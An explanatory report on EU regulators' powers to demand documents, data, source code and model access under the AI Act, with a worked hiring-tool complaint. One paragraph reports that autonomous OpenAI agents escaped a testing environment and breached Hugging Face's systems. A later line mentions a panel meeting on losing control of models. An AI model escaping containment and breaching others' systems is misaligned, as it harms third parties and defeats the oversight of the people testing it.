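# Regulators' access to AI systems: obtaining logs and data and commissioning independent tests

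## What regulators ask to see, and who holds it

Public authorities that supervise artificial intelligence (AI) have gained legal powers to check what companies say about their products. Depending on the law, they can demand documents, data and records, run their own inputs through a system, or appoint outside experts to test it. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and which the EU amended in July 2026. Other EU laws, and laws in the UK, the US and Asia, contain related powers. An authority must first work out which companies to ask, because several companies usually contribute to one AI product and each holds only some of the evidence.

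### Models, systems and the companies behind them

An AI model is the trained core of a product. It consists mostly of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. An AI system is the whole product, made up of one or more models and the instructions, databases, filters and screens around them.

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. Its rules for models cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and fit into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The Act classes the most capable of these models as having systemic risk and gives their makers extra duties. For systems, the heaviest duties apply to those classed as high-risk, which are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and policing, and systems in certain regulated products under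 Annex I.

The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system or model and places it on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a system so that the system becomes high-risk (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants may therefore become a provider, even though it did not build the chatbot.

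The evidence regulators need about a hiring tool can be spread among several holders. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a recruitment system that uses another company's general-purpose model without further training. Software extracts structured information from CVs and job descriptions, then turns each into a list of numbers. It either scores candidates by how closely their numbers match the job's or has the language model generate a score. It then uses the scores to produce a ranked shortlist, and a human recruiter makes the decision.

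Suppose three separate firms are involved in a hiring tool: a model company sells access to its model over the internet, a vendor builds the tool on that model, and an employer uses it. The model company has the weights and the training data. The vendor has neither, because it only sends requests to the model and gets answers back. If it had picked a model with freely downloadable weights, it would have the weights, but usually not the training data. The vendor does have the instructions it gives the model, the scoring code, the test data and the test results.

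Logs are the records a system automatically makes of events while it runs. The vendor or the employer holds them, depending on who runs the software, and the model company may keep its own record of the requests it received. Only the employer knows whom it interviewed and hired. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) point out in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed also control applicant data that an audit needs and have no obligation to share it.

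The firms cannot see much of each other's material either. Punzi and colleagues explain that the Act entitles the vendor only to a high-level description of the model and its origins. The fuller technical file, which includes the training methods and the reasons for key design choices, goes to the AI Office and national authorities. A regulator can therefore learn more about the model than the vendor that built on it, even though the vendor is legally responsible for showing that the tool complies. The Act requires the two firms to agree in writing on how the vendor will get the information it needs. The AI Office may recommend template contract terms, but it had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote.

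Putting the duty on the wrong firm causes problems, because a firm that cannot inspect an algorithm is poorly placed to answer for it. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires employers to obtain yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools but places no obligation on vendors, who can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required reports, though that figure does not separate employers who could not get an audit from those who did not bother or thought the law did not cover them.

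### What an authority can ask for

The table runs from the least to the most intrusive request, using the hiring tool as the example.

| Request | Who holds it | Question it can answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation: technical files, test reports, instructions for use | Vendor for the tool, model company for the model | How does the provider describe the system, and on what grounds does it consider the system lawful? |
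| Data sets for training and testing | Model company for training, vendor for testing the tool | Do the data resemble the people whom the tool now ranks? |
| Logs, with the employer's outcome records | Whoever runs the software; employer for outcomes | What did the tool do with a given applicant, and what happened next? |
| Black-box access: sending inputs and seeing outputs | Vendor or employer can open an account | How does the tool respond to CVs that the authority has written itself? |
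| Source code | Vendor for the tool, model company for its own software | Does the software do what the documents describe, for instance when it filters out candidates before scoring? |
| Weights, through white-box access to the model's internals | Model company | What inside the model produces a behaviour, and what else can the model do? |
| Premises and staff | All three firms | What do the people who built or run the tool know that nobody wrote down? |

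The order is rough, since a log full of CVs may be more sensitive than a page of code, but it follows a sensible measure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes stronger access as bringing an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving resources aside.

Terms for types of access vary between authors. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "outside-the-box" for access to documents, code, data and the company's internal findings, and reserves "white-box" for access to the weights and the calculations inside the model. Other writers count source code as white-box.

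The law does not grant the levels of access in order. The AI Act gives national authorities training data fairly readily, but source code only as a last resort. It is less clear about black-box access, which means feeding new data to a model and checking its responses. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) interprets the right to data sets as normally excluding this.

### Why documents alone can fall short

Annex IV of the Act requires the provider's technical file for a high-risk system to describe the system's design choices, the origin and labelling of its data and its accuracy for specific groups of people, and to include signed and dated test reports. Querying the system would not reveal most of this. Casper and colleagues add that such material helps testers design better-targeted tests.

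The file's weakness is that the provider wrote it and chose the tests it describes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what outsiders typically cannot establish from the information AI companies publish: the exact conditions of a test, whether its result carries over to other settings, and whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. A regulator can demand the unpublished version, which helps establish the test conditions but is less useful when the company never ran the relevant test.

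Files also describe parts separately, so they can miss harm that comes from how the parts combine. In an example from Sharma and Molamohammadi, a CV parser shows no bias by itself but contributes to discrimination once a vendor joins it to a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. The shortlist could be unfair even if each supplier's paperwork were accurate. Files can also become outdated, because the model company can update its model without the vendor's involvement, and the vendor's test report then describes an earlier version of the product.

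*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access, which lets the authority query the system, as the minimum because it yields evidence about the specific system under audit. That holds only if the answers come from that system, and a dishonest company could have a different one answer. Querying without documents also gives limited assurance. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) rates black-box access, with little information and little time, as enough only for basic assurance.

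### Why companies resist

Companies give four main reasons for keeping access narrow: trade secrets, security, personal data and cost. The worry about trade secrets is well founded. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people with only ordinary query access have worked out a model's characteristics, extracted training data and trained a rival model on the answers. Sharing the weights is riskier, because anyone with a copy has the model, and nobody can recall a leaked copy. Personal data is a concern because the hiring tool's logs contain the careers and home addresses of people who only applied for a job. Cost is also a real concern, since somebody has to build a secure place for the testing, pay for the computing and spare the engineers who understand the system.

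These reasons weigh more against publishing the material than against showing it to a regulator. Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to keep information confidential, request only data that are strictly necessary, protect the data, and delete them after use. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under controlled terms. The authority or its experts could still suffer a breach, but that risk is much more a reason to take care over where and how the inspection happens than to refuse it.

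Regulators can also sometimes accept one kind of access in place of another. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the auditors' size, how many queries they could make and how much of a model they could see. Extra queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access to the model when the task was to measure the gap in its average predictions between two groups. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the answer to one input as the answer to another. The first result suggests that an authority worried about discrimination in a hiring tool might accept many queries instead of the weights. However, that result comes from 1,650 small classifiers with synthetic data, so it is only weak evidence about commercial products.

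Where no law sets the terms of an investigation, the company can set them. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the inquiry covered seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

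### The authorities

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that enforce the AI Act's rules on AI systems. Their name and many of their powers come from EU product-safety law. The responsible body depends on the sector, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. Financial supervisors normally cover systems directly connected with financial services, and data protection authorities (or bodies that meet the same conditions) cover police and migration uses. A bank's financial supervisor would therefore normally oversee the bank's credit-scoring system but probably not its hiring tool, since recruiting staff is not a financial service.

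The European Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models and supervises them through its AI Office. The 2026 amendment extended that exclusive competence to most systems whose provider, or another firm in the same group, made the underlying model, and to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. In the three-firm example, the AI Office supervises the model company, and a national authority supervises the vendor and the employer. If the model company sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would also supervise it as the tool's provider, while the national authority would still supervise the employer. If a national authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information.

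Bodies that protect fundamental rights enforce laws other than the AI Act, such as the ban on discrimination, where AI is used. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission gives equality bodies and national human rights institutions as examples, and asks for changes that would let them obtain and understand AI Act documentation promptly. Under the amended Act, these bodies request the documentation through the market surveillance authority. If it does not show whether someone's rights were infringed, they can ask that authority to organise a test of the AI system. They keep any direct powers that other laws give them, according to recital 36 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

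Public AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are government centres of technical expertise that test advanced models, largely by agreement with the companies. They do not enforce the AI Act. In the EU, the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, advises and supports the AI Office and the national authorities.

### When the AI Act applies

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Three dates matter most for access:

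- 2 August 2026: the Commission, acting through the AI Office, began enforcing the duties of general-purpose model providers. Its powers include demanding information, obtaining access to models for evaluation and, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) summarises them, fining a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.
- 2 December 2027: the duties for high-risk systems under Annex III begin to apply. Hiring tools belong here.
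- 2 August 2028: the same duties begin to apply to high-risk systems in the products that Annex I covers.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms all three. The high-risk duties were originally due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. Recital 40 attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

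Some products will remain exempt after the new dates. Under the grace period described in Recital 39, a provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant design change ends the exemption. It is unclear how long the exemption would cover a hiring tool whose underlying model changes every few months, and vendors and authorities will probably disagree about which updates are significant.

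The postponement covers the quality standards for high-risk systems and also the articles that require providers to draw up the technical file, build in logging, keep the logs and hand them over on request. So the law already provides for a market surveillance authority for a hiring tool, but the AI Act does not yet require the records that authority would ask for. Until December 2027, an investigation of that tool has to rest mainly on other law, including data protection and equality law, unless the authority suspects a practice the Act already bans, such as inferring workers' emotions.

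## Demanding access to a high-risk system under the EU AI Act

A national authority investigating a high-risk system uses two laws. The AI Act contains the rules specific to AI, and Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products already on the market, sets out inspectors' general powers. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 74 of the Act applies the older regulation to every AI system the Act covers and adds deployers to the companies subject to it. An authority can therefore use the general powers against an employer that uses an AI hiring tool as well as the vendor that sells it.

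Most of these powers have applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the high-risk duties that they mainly serve to enforce.

### What can open a case

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the market surveillance authority, whether or not they were harmed. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't require it to open a case or set a deadline for a reply. For systems under the AI Office, the Commission has launched a public complaint tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

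A rejected job applicant rarely knows what the software did. Article 86 should help, because it entitles people to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision, so the applicant has something concrete to cite in a complaint.

Providers must also report serious incidents, a term that includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Such reports are probably less likely to trigger a case about a hiring tool than one about a medical device, because discrimination tends to show up as a pattern across many applicants, and the provider may never notice a single event worth reporting. An authority can also start a case on its own initiative.

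Under Article 79, the authority must evaluate any AI system, high-risk or not, once it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 80, it must also check a provider's claim that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, once it has sufficient reason to doubt the claim. Providers judge for themselves whether a listed system qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3), which covers systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task. A tool that ranks applicants should rarely qualify, since the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A provider that misclassifies a system to escape the rules faces a fine.

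Authorities can look for doubtful exemption claims in the EU's database of AI systems, where providers relying on the exemption must register. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, notes that the 2026 amendment kept this duty but weakened it by no longer requiring providers to summarise their grounds for the claim or list the member states where they offer the system. An authority can still see in the database that a provider claims the exemption, but it will have to write to the provider to learn why.

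### Documents, data and source code

Article 74(12) requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the authority full access to the system's documentation and to the data sets used to develop it, including the training data, the validation data used to tune the system and the testing data used to measure its performance. Where appropriate, the provider must provide remote access, for example through an application programming interface (API) that lets the authority's software retrieve the material. The authority may ask only for what is relevant and necessary to its tasks.

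The national authority may have to go through the AI Office to get information about a model that another company made. Under Article 75(3), the authority must first make all appropriate efforts to obtain the information itself, and it must give reasons for its request. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant.

Source code is harder to get. Under Article 74(13) the authority must make a reasoned request and satisfy both of these conditions:

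- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which cover matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.
- It has exhausted the tests and checks that it could base on the provider's data and documents, or those checks have proved insufficient.

The second condition is met if other tests are either "exhausted" or "insufficient", so the authority need not try every conceivable test before asking. Together, the two conditions still limit access to a fairly narrow set of cases. If testing has already proved a breach, the vendor can argue that the authority no longer needs the code. If testing has found nothing, the authority will struggle to explain why it needs the code. Its case is strongest when tests reveal a troubling pattern but not the cause.

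Article 74 does not mention weights. An authority that wanted them would have to argue that they count as data or technical specifications under the general powers.

### Inspections and covert purchases

Article 14(4) of Regulation 2019/1020 (consolidated version, EUR-Lex, 2024) lists the minimum powers each member state must give its authorities. The table applies the most relevant ones to a hiring tool. The last column reflects Article 74(5) of the AI Act, which lets authorities use two of the powers remotely.

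| Power | Example | Remote use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand documents, data and technical information, including access to embedded software | The employer's logs and hiring outcomes | A written demand needs no visit |
| Demand information on the supply chain and on technically identical products | The name of the underlying model and the other employers using the tool | A written demand needs no visit |
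| Inspect on site without notice | Watching the vendor's engineers run the tool | Yes |
| Enter business premises to obtain evidence | Copying records at the vendor's office | Not mentioned |
| Acquire samples, under a cover identity if need be, and reverse-engineer them | Subscribing to the tool as an invented employer | Yes |

The covert purchase may prove the most useful of these powers for AI. It lets an authority query a system even if the right to data sets does not cover querying. The vendor also does not know who is asking, so it is less likely to prepare a better-behaved version for the inspector. But a vendor may check that its customers are real employers, and an authority can learn less by reverse-engineering a service on the vendor's servers than a program it can take apart on its own machines.

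Procedural rules slow the use of these powers. Authorities must act proportionately, and each member state decides whether its authority uses a power directly, through another public body or only after applying to a court. Before issuing a measure or order, the authority must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond, though it can skip this step in urgent cases. The measure or order must state its exact grounds and the available remedies. If the evidence is in another member state, the authority can ask its counterpart there, which has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant. The counterpart may refuse if the request is poorly substantiated or would seriously disrupt its own work.

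### When the AI Office has the case

The AI Office has exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, but the amending regulation on EUR-Lex lists several exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI in Annex I products and in critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. So if a bank trained its own model and built a credit-scoring system on it, the bank's financial supervisor would oversee that system.

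A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why.

Article 75a gives the AI Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority and sets out how it must use them. The AI Office can ask for documents, data sets and source code by simple request or by decision. A company may decline a simple request, but if it answers, it must not give incorrect or misleading information. A decision obliges the company to answer, though the company can challenge it before the Court of Justice of the EU. In either case, misleading replies can bring fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. Only a decision allows the AI Office to impose daily penalties, of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, until the company complies.

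The AI Office can inspect remotely or in person. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and record their answers, and seal rooms or files while the inspection lasts. If someone obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask what grounds the AI Office has for its suspicion, but may not demand its case file or question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule whether the AI Office's decision was lawful.

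The right of entry applies only within the EU. If a company's engineers and servers are in California, a remote inspection or a written order will often be the only practical choice.

Article 75a(6) also lets the AI Office order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain it, or to retain data and documents. The retention order matters because logs and old versions of a model can be lost while a request is in dispute. The regulation describes both orders as additions to the ordinary market surveillance powers, which suggests that national authorities do not have them under the Act. National authorities also seem to lack the express right to question staff during an inspection. National law can fill these gaps, since Article 14(4) only sets a minimum, but the powers a vendor faces may then depend on where it has its office.

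It is less clear whether an order to provide access could also cover source code. Recital 33 of the amending regulation says that the AI Office may not avoid the limits on a specific power by using a related general one. By that logic, the AI Office should have to meet the two source-code conditions whichever power it uses, though the articles do not say so explicitly.

Under Article 75a(8), the AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a similar limit applies to investigations of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Officials can use information from one regime in the other only if the company agrees. Two Commission teams investigating the same recommendation system could therefore need the company's consent to use each other's evidence.

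### Who else may see the evidence

Article 77 now requires a body protecting fundamental rights to request AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer if it does not already have them. Before the amendment, the body could request the documents itself and had only to inform the authority. The extra step could slow access, because the only deadline is "without undue delay". But the amendment also extends the right beyond the high-risk systems in Annex III and requires the authority to supply the material in accessible language and machine-readable form. The body must still show that it needs the documents to fulfil its mandate.

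If the documents do not settle the matter and the body makes a reasoned request for a test of a high-risk system, the market surveillance authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. This could matter a good deal because an equality body knows discrimination law but may have nobody who can test software, while a product-safety authority may have people who can test software but nobody who knows discrimination law. IHREC had asked for changes to ensure that authorities bring fundamental rights expertise into enforcement.

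It is uncertain how Article 77 works when the AI Office holds the file. An equality body wants the documents so it can enforce equality law, but the AI Office may use its information only for the purposes of the AI Act. Helping such bodies is arguably one of those purposes, but a company could contest the transfer.

Article 78 on confidentiality binds everyone who handles the material. It protects trade secrets, explicitly including source code, as well as the integrity of inspections, security interests and legal proceedings. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are themselves the providers of certain high-risk systems, the technical file stays on their premises, and only inspectors with suitable security clearance may see it. Regulators may still share information with their counterparts and issue warnings. These articles give the complainant no right to see what the regulator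 finds.

### A complaint about a hiring tool

Suppose in March 2028 a woman complains that an employer's hiring tool keeps rejecting her. She suspects it marks her down for the two years she spent at home with a child. The vendor built the tool on another company's model and first sold it in January 2028, after the high-risk rules began to apply.

The authority first checks that it has jurisdiction. The AI Office does not supervise the tool, because a company other than the vendor made the model. The vendor has registered the tool as high-risk, so the authority does not need to dispute its classification under Article 80.

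The authority first writes to the vendor, citing Article 74(12), to request the technical file, the test reports and the test data. It also uses its general powers to ask which model and version the tool runs on. In a second letter, it asks the employer for the logs of the woman's applications and the outcomes of other candidates. Because Article 78 allows the authority to request only data that are strictly necessary, it limits this request to six months of applications for similar jobs.

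In its reports, the vendor compares scores for men and women but never mentions career breaks, and few CVs in the test data contain one. The authority now has sufficient reason to suspect a risk to fundamental rights, so under Article 79 it must evaluate the tool against all the Act's requirements and inform the equality body. The equality body obtains the file through the authority, cannot answer the question from it, and asks for a test.

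Staff at the authority open an account as an invented employer and submit several hundred pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year employment gap. The tool usually ranks the CV with the gap lower, but the test doesn't show why. The language model may have learned the preference from its training data, or the vendor may have written a rule that deducts points for months out of work. The vendor denies having such a rule.

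At this point a source code request has a good chance of succeeding. The authority can argue that it needs the code to judge whether the vendor's risk management covered the scoring method, as the Act requires, and that the documents and tests cannot show which of the two explanations is correct. At the same time, it asks the AI Office for information about the model.

The code does contain the rule, and the authority concludes that the tool breaches the Act. From then on, the case is subject to the deadlines in Articles 79 and 81 of the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke.

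| Step | Time limit |
| --- | --- |
| The authority investigates and reaches a finding | None |
| The vendor comments on the planned order | At least 10 working days, unless the matter is urgent |
| The vendor corrects, withdraws or recalls the tool | Set by the authority, at most 15 working days |
| If the vendor fails to act, the authority restricts or bans the tool in its country and notifies the Commission and the other member states | Notification without undue delay |
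| Another authority or the Commission objects | Within three months of the notification |
| The Commission decides whether the national measure was justified | Within six months of the notification |

If nobody objects within three months, the Act treats the measure as justified. For practices the Act bans, the last two periods are 30 and 60 days.

If the authority allows the minimum time for comments and the full 15 working days for correction, the vendor could lose access to the EU market about five weeks after receiving the draft order. Five weeks is plenty of time to delete a rule from the code. If the cause had been in the model, the vendor could not have retrained it and would have had to add a correction, switch to another model or withdraw the tool. The vendor must apply any remedy to every copy it has sold in the EU. The investigation before the finding could last years without breaching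 any deadline in these articles.

If the vendor had no technical file, Article 83 would let the authority order it to produce one, and restrict the tool if it did not, without having to prove bias. If the tool met every requirement but still endangered applicants' rights, Article 82 would require the authority to consult the equality body and then demand measures to remove the danger.

### What authorities can check before December 2027

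The same complaint made today would stall soon after the first letter. The postponement covers the quality requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III and also the definition of high-risk systems in Section 1. Article 74(12) and (13) give access to high-risk systems, so a vendor can argue that neither paragraph applies to anything yet. An authority could answer that the legislators would hardly have let Article 74 start in August 2026 with nothing to apply to.

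Even if the authority won that argument, it would gain little. It can ask for source code only to assess conformity with Section 2, whose requirements do not yet apply to the tool. It therefore cannot meet the first condition for source-code access before 2 December 2027. It could ask for documents, but the vendor need not have written them. It could also run an Article 79 evaluation, but only against the duties already in force.

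Those duties are the Act's bans on certain practices, the transparency rules in Article 50 and a mild duty to support staff's understanding of AI. Bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images have also applied since 2 December 2026. An authority can use the general powers to enforce all of these. It could inspect a company whose video-interview software allegedly infers applicants' emotions, or pose as an applicant to check whether an interview chatbot discloses that it is an AI. It cannot yet use the Act to check whether a hiring tool is accurate for different groups, whether its training data were suitable, whether it keeps logs or whether a recruiter can override it.

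The source-code rule in Article 74(13) has another problem that will remain after 2027. Its first condition covers only the requirements in Section 2, and the bans are in Article 5, so suspicion of a banned practice does not satisfy it even when the high-risk rules apply. An authority that wanted code to prove emotion recognition would have to rely on its general power over embedded software or on reverse-engineering, and the vendor would reply that the stricter rule in Article 74(13) takes precedence. This looks more like an oversight than a choice, since it makes code harder to obtain for the practices that the Act treats as worst.

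Article 111(2) extends the gap with a grace period for existing products, though this does not cover the bans. If the vendor in the example had sold its first copy in November 2027 and had not changed the design significantly since, the authority might have had no basis for requesting the file. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a ministry's hiring tool has a final compliance date, but a private employer's does not. Vendors therefore have an incentive to sell at least one copy before the deadline.

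Investigations after 2027 will thus often begin with a dispute about when a system was sold and whether its design has changed since. The authority will want records of both, but the vendor may answer that the Act, including its investigative powers, does not apply to an older system. A company could then avoid scrutiny by claiming the exemption, even though the authority needs the records to check that claim. A sensible reading would require the vendor to prove that it qualifies, although the article does not say who bears the burden of proof.

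### How many authorities are in place

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and most missed the deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. According to a tracker on artificialintelligenceact.eu, by 17 June nine countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and the separate authority that oversees certification bodies. Another 12 had partly completed the designations, and six had designated no authority.

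The delay already affects complaints. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had not designated a supervisor or set up a route for complaints, although the transparency rules had just begun to apply there.

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, reports far more authorities than the trackers do and says that member states did notify them. CMS's count probably includes the many existing product-safety authorities, which Article 74(3) makes responsible by default for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. The trackers look for bodies that a country has chosen specifically for the AI Act. A hiring tool is not a regulated product, so the trackers' lower numbers are the better guide to whether anyone would deal with a complaint about one.

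A designated authority may still lack the capacity to enforce the Act. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland was among the first countries to be ready and had split the work among some 15 authorities. This makes use of their sector knowledge but may leave each authority with few people who can test software. There is little public information on staff and budgets. At EU level, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Commission must report on the national authorities' money, technology and staff by 2 August 2028, eight months after the rules for hiring tools begin to apply.

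## Demanding access to a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act

Only the Commission can enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models, so a national authority that traces a problem to the underlying model has to go to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission's powers over these providers are in Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101, and have been in force since 2 August 2026.

The duties the Commission enforces took effect a year before its powers to enforce them. Under Article 53, providers must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.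 Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the Commission can do less about older models for now.

| Step | What the Commission can obtain | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured dialogue | Whatever the provider agrees to explain | None |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Documents and written answers | Necessary to assess compliance |
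| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model | Information was insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Changes by the provider, or a restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Intentional or negligent breach, after a hearing |

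The Commission does not have to go through every row of the table. For example, it could fine a provider for not publishing a training-data summary, without ever testing the model.

### Dialogue and written requests

In a structured dialogue, the AI Office asks a provider about its internal tests, safeguards and procedures. The Office can choose to hold one before requesting information, access or measures. Article 101 sets no fine for declining, but a provider still has good reason to take part, since the dialogue may persuade the AI Office to ask for less.

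Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. In the request, it must give the legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The provider's lawyers may answer, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

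The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to request information from a model's provider if the panel needs it for its own work. Companies that build on a model can also prompt a request by complaining to the AI Office under Article 89. For example, if the vendor of a hiring tool cannot get the documentation its model supplier owes it, the vendor can complain, and the AI Office can then demand the documentation from the supplier.

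It is unclear how soon a provider can be fined for ignoring a request. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a December 2026 article by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that the Commission titled its first requests "Simple request for information". Euractiv's August article, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, says that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and that ignoring the second exposes the company to a fine. This resembles the split between simple requests and binding decisions in Article 75a, which covers AI systems. However, Article 91 as adopted in 2024 has no such split, and Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine. The Commission therefore appears to have chosen to make the first request without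 the threat of a fine, and a provider would be unwise to rely on that.

### The two grounds for an evaluation

An evaluation means that the AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints, test the model themselves. The text of the European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two alternative grounds:

- The AI Office wants to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
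- The AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

The first ground applies to any general-purpose model, but the AI Office can rely on it only after requesting information. The article doesn't define "insufficient". A provider might argue that a complete set of documents rules out an evaluation. The AI Office could answer that even a complete set may be insufficient, because the provider wrote it and chose the tests. The AI Office's reading fits the article better, because the ground depends on whether the information is enough to assess compliance, not on whether the provider has answered every question.

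The second ground covers only models with systemic risk. It doesn't require an earlier request for information, so it is quicker in an emergency. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's approval.

The Commission can request access to the model to carry out the evaluation. The request must give the legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out the procedural details. When the Commission makes the request by formal decision, it must specify the technical means and conditions of access, which can range from an API to the weights. A provider can challenge such a decision in the EU courts, but under the EU treaties the decision continues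 to apply unless the court suspends it.

The AI Office can get source code more easily than a national authority can in a case about a high-risk system. Article 92 lists source code among the means of access, without the two conditions that bind a national authority, and the implementing regulation requires only that the access be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. The AI Office could therefore see a model company's code at a stage when a national authority would still be reviewing a vendor's test reports.

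### How the Scientific Panel raises an alert

Article 90 lets the Scientific Panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that a model meets the conditions for classification as having systemic risk. Article 92 mentions only alerts about a concrete risk as a reason to evaluate a model. An alert about classification can instead bring a provider under the heavier duties of Article 55.

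The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact point at the provider. The panel may add information it has gathered itself. Most of its members work in academia, according to the European Commission's page on the panel, so they may spot a risk in published research before the provider reports one. They depend on the Commission to request unpublished material on their behalf.

After an alert, the Commission may choose to use any of its powers over model providers to examine the matter, once it has informed the Board. It doesn't have to wait for an alert, because the words "in particular" in Article 92 make an alert only one possible trigger. But a provider would find it hard to argue that an evaluation lacked a basis if independent experts had asked for one in a written alert.

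The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about losing control of models, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that helps improve AI. The Commission's page reports the meeting but mentions no alert.

### Measures, commitments and fines

Article 93 lists three kinds of measure that the Commission can request. As adopted in 2024, it covers:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative;
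- measures to reduce risk, where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk;
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

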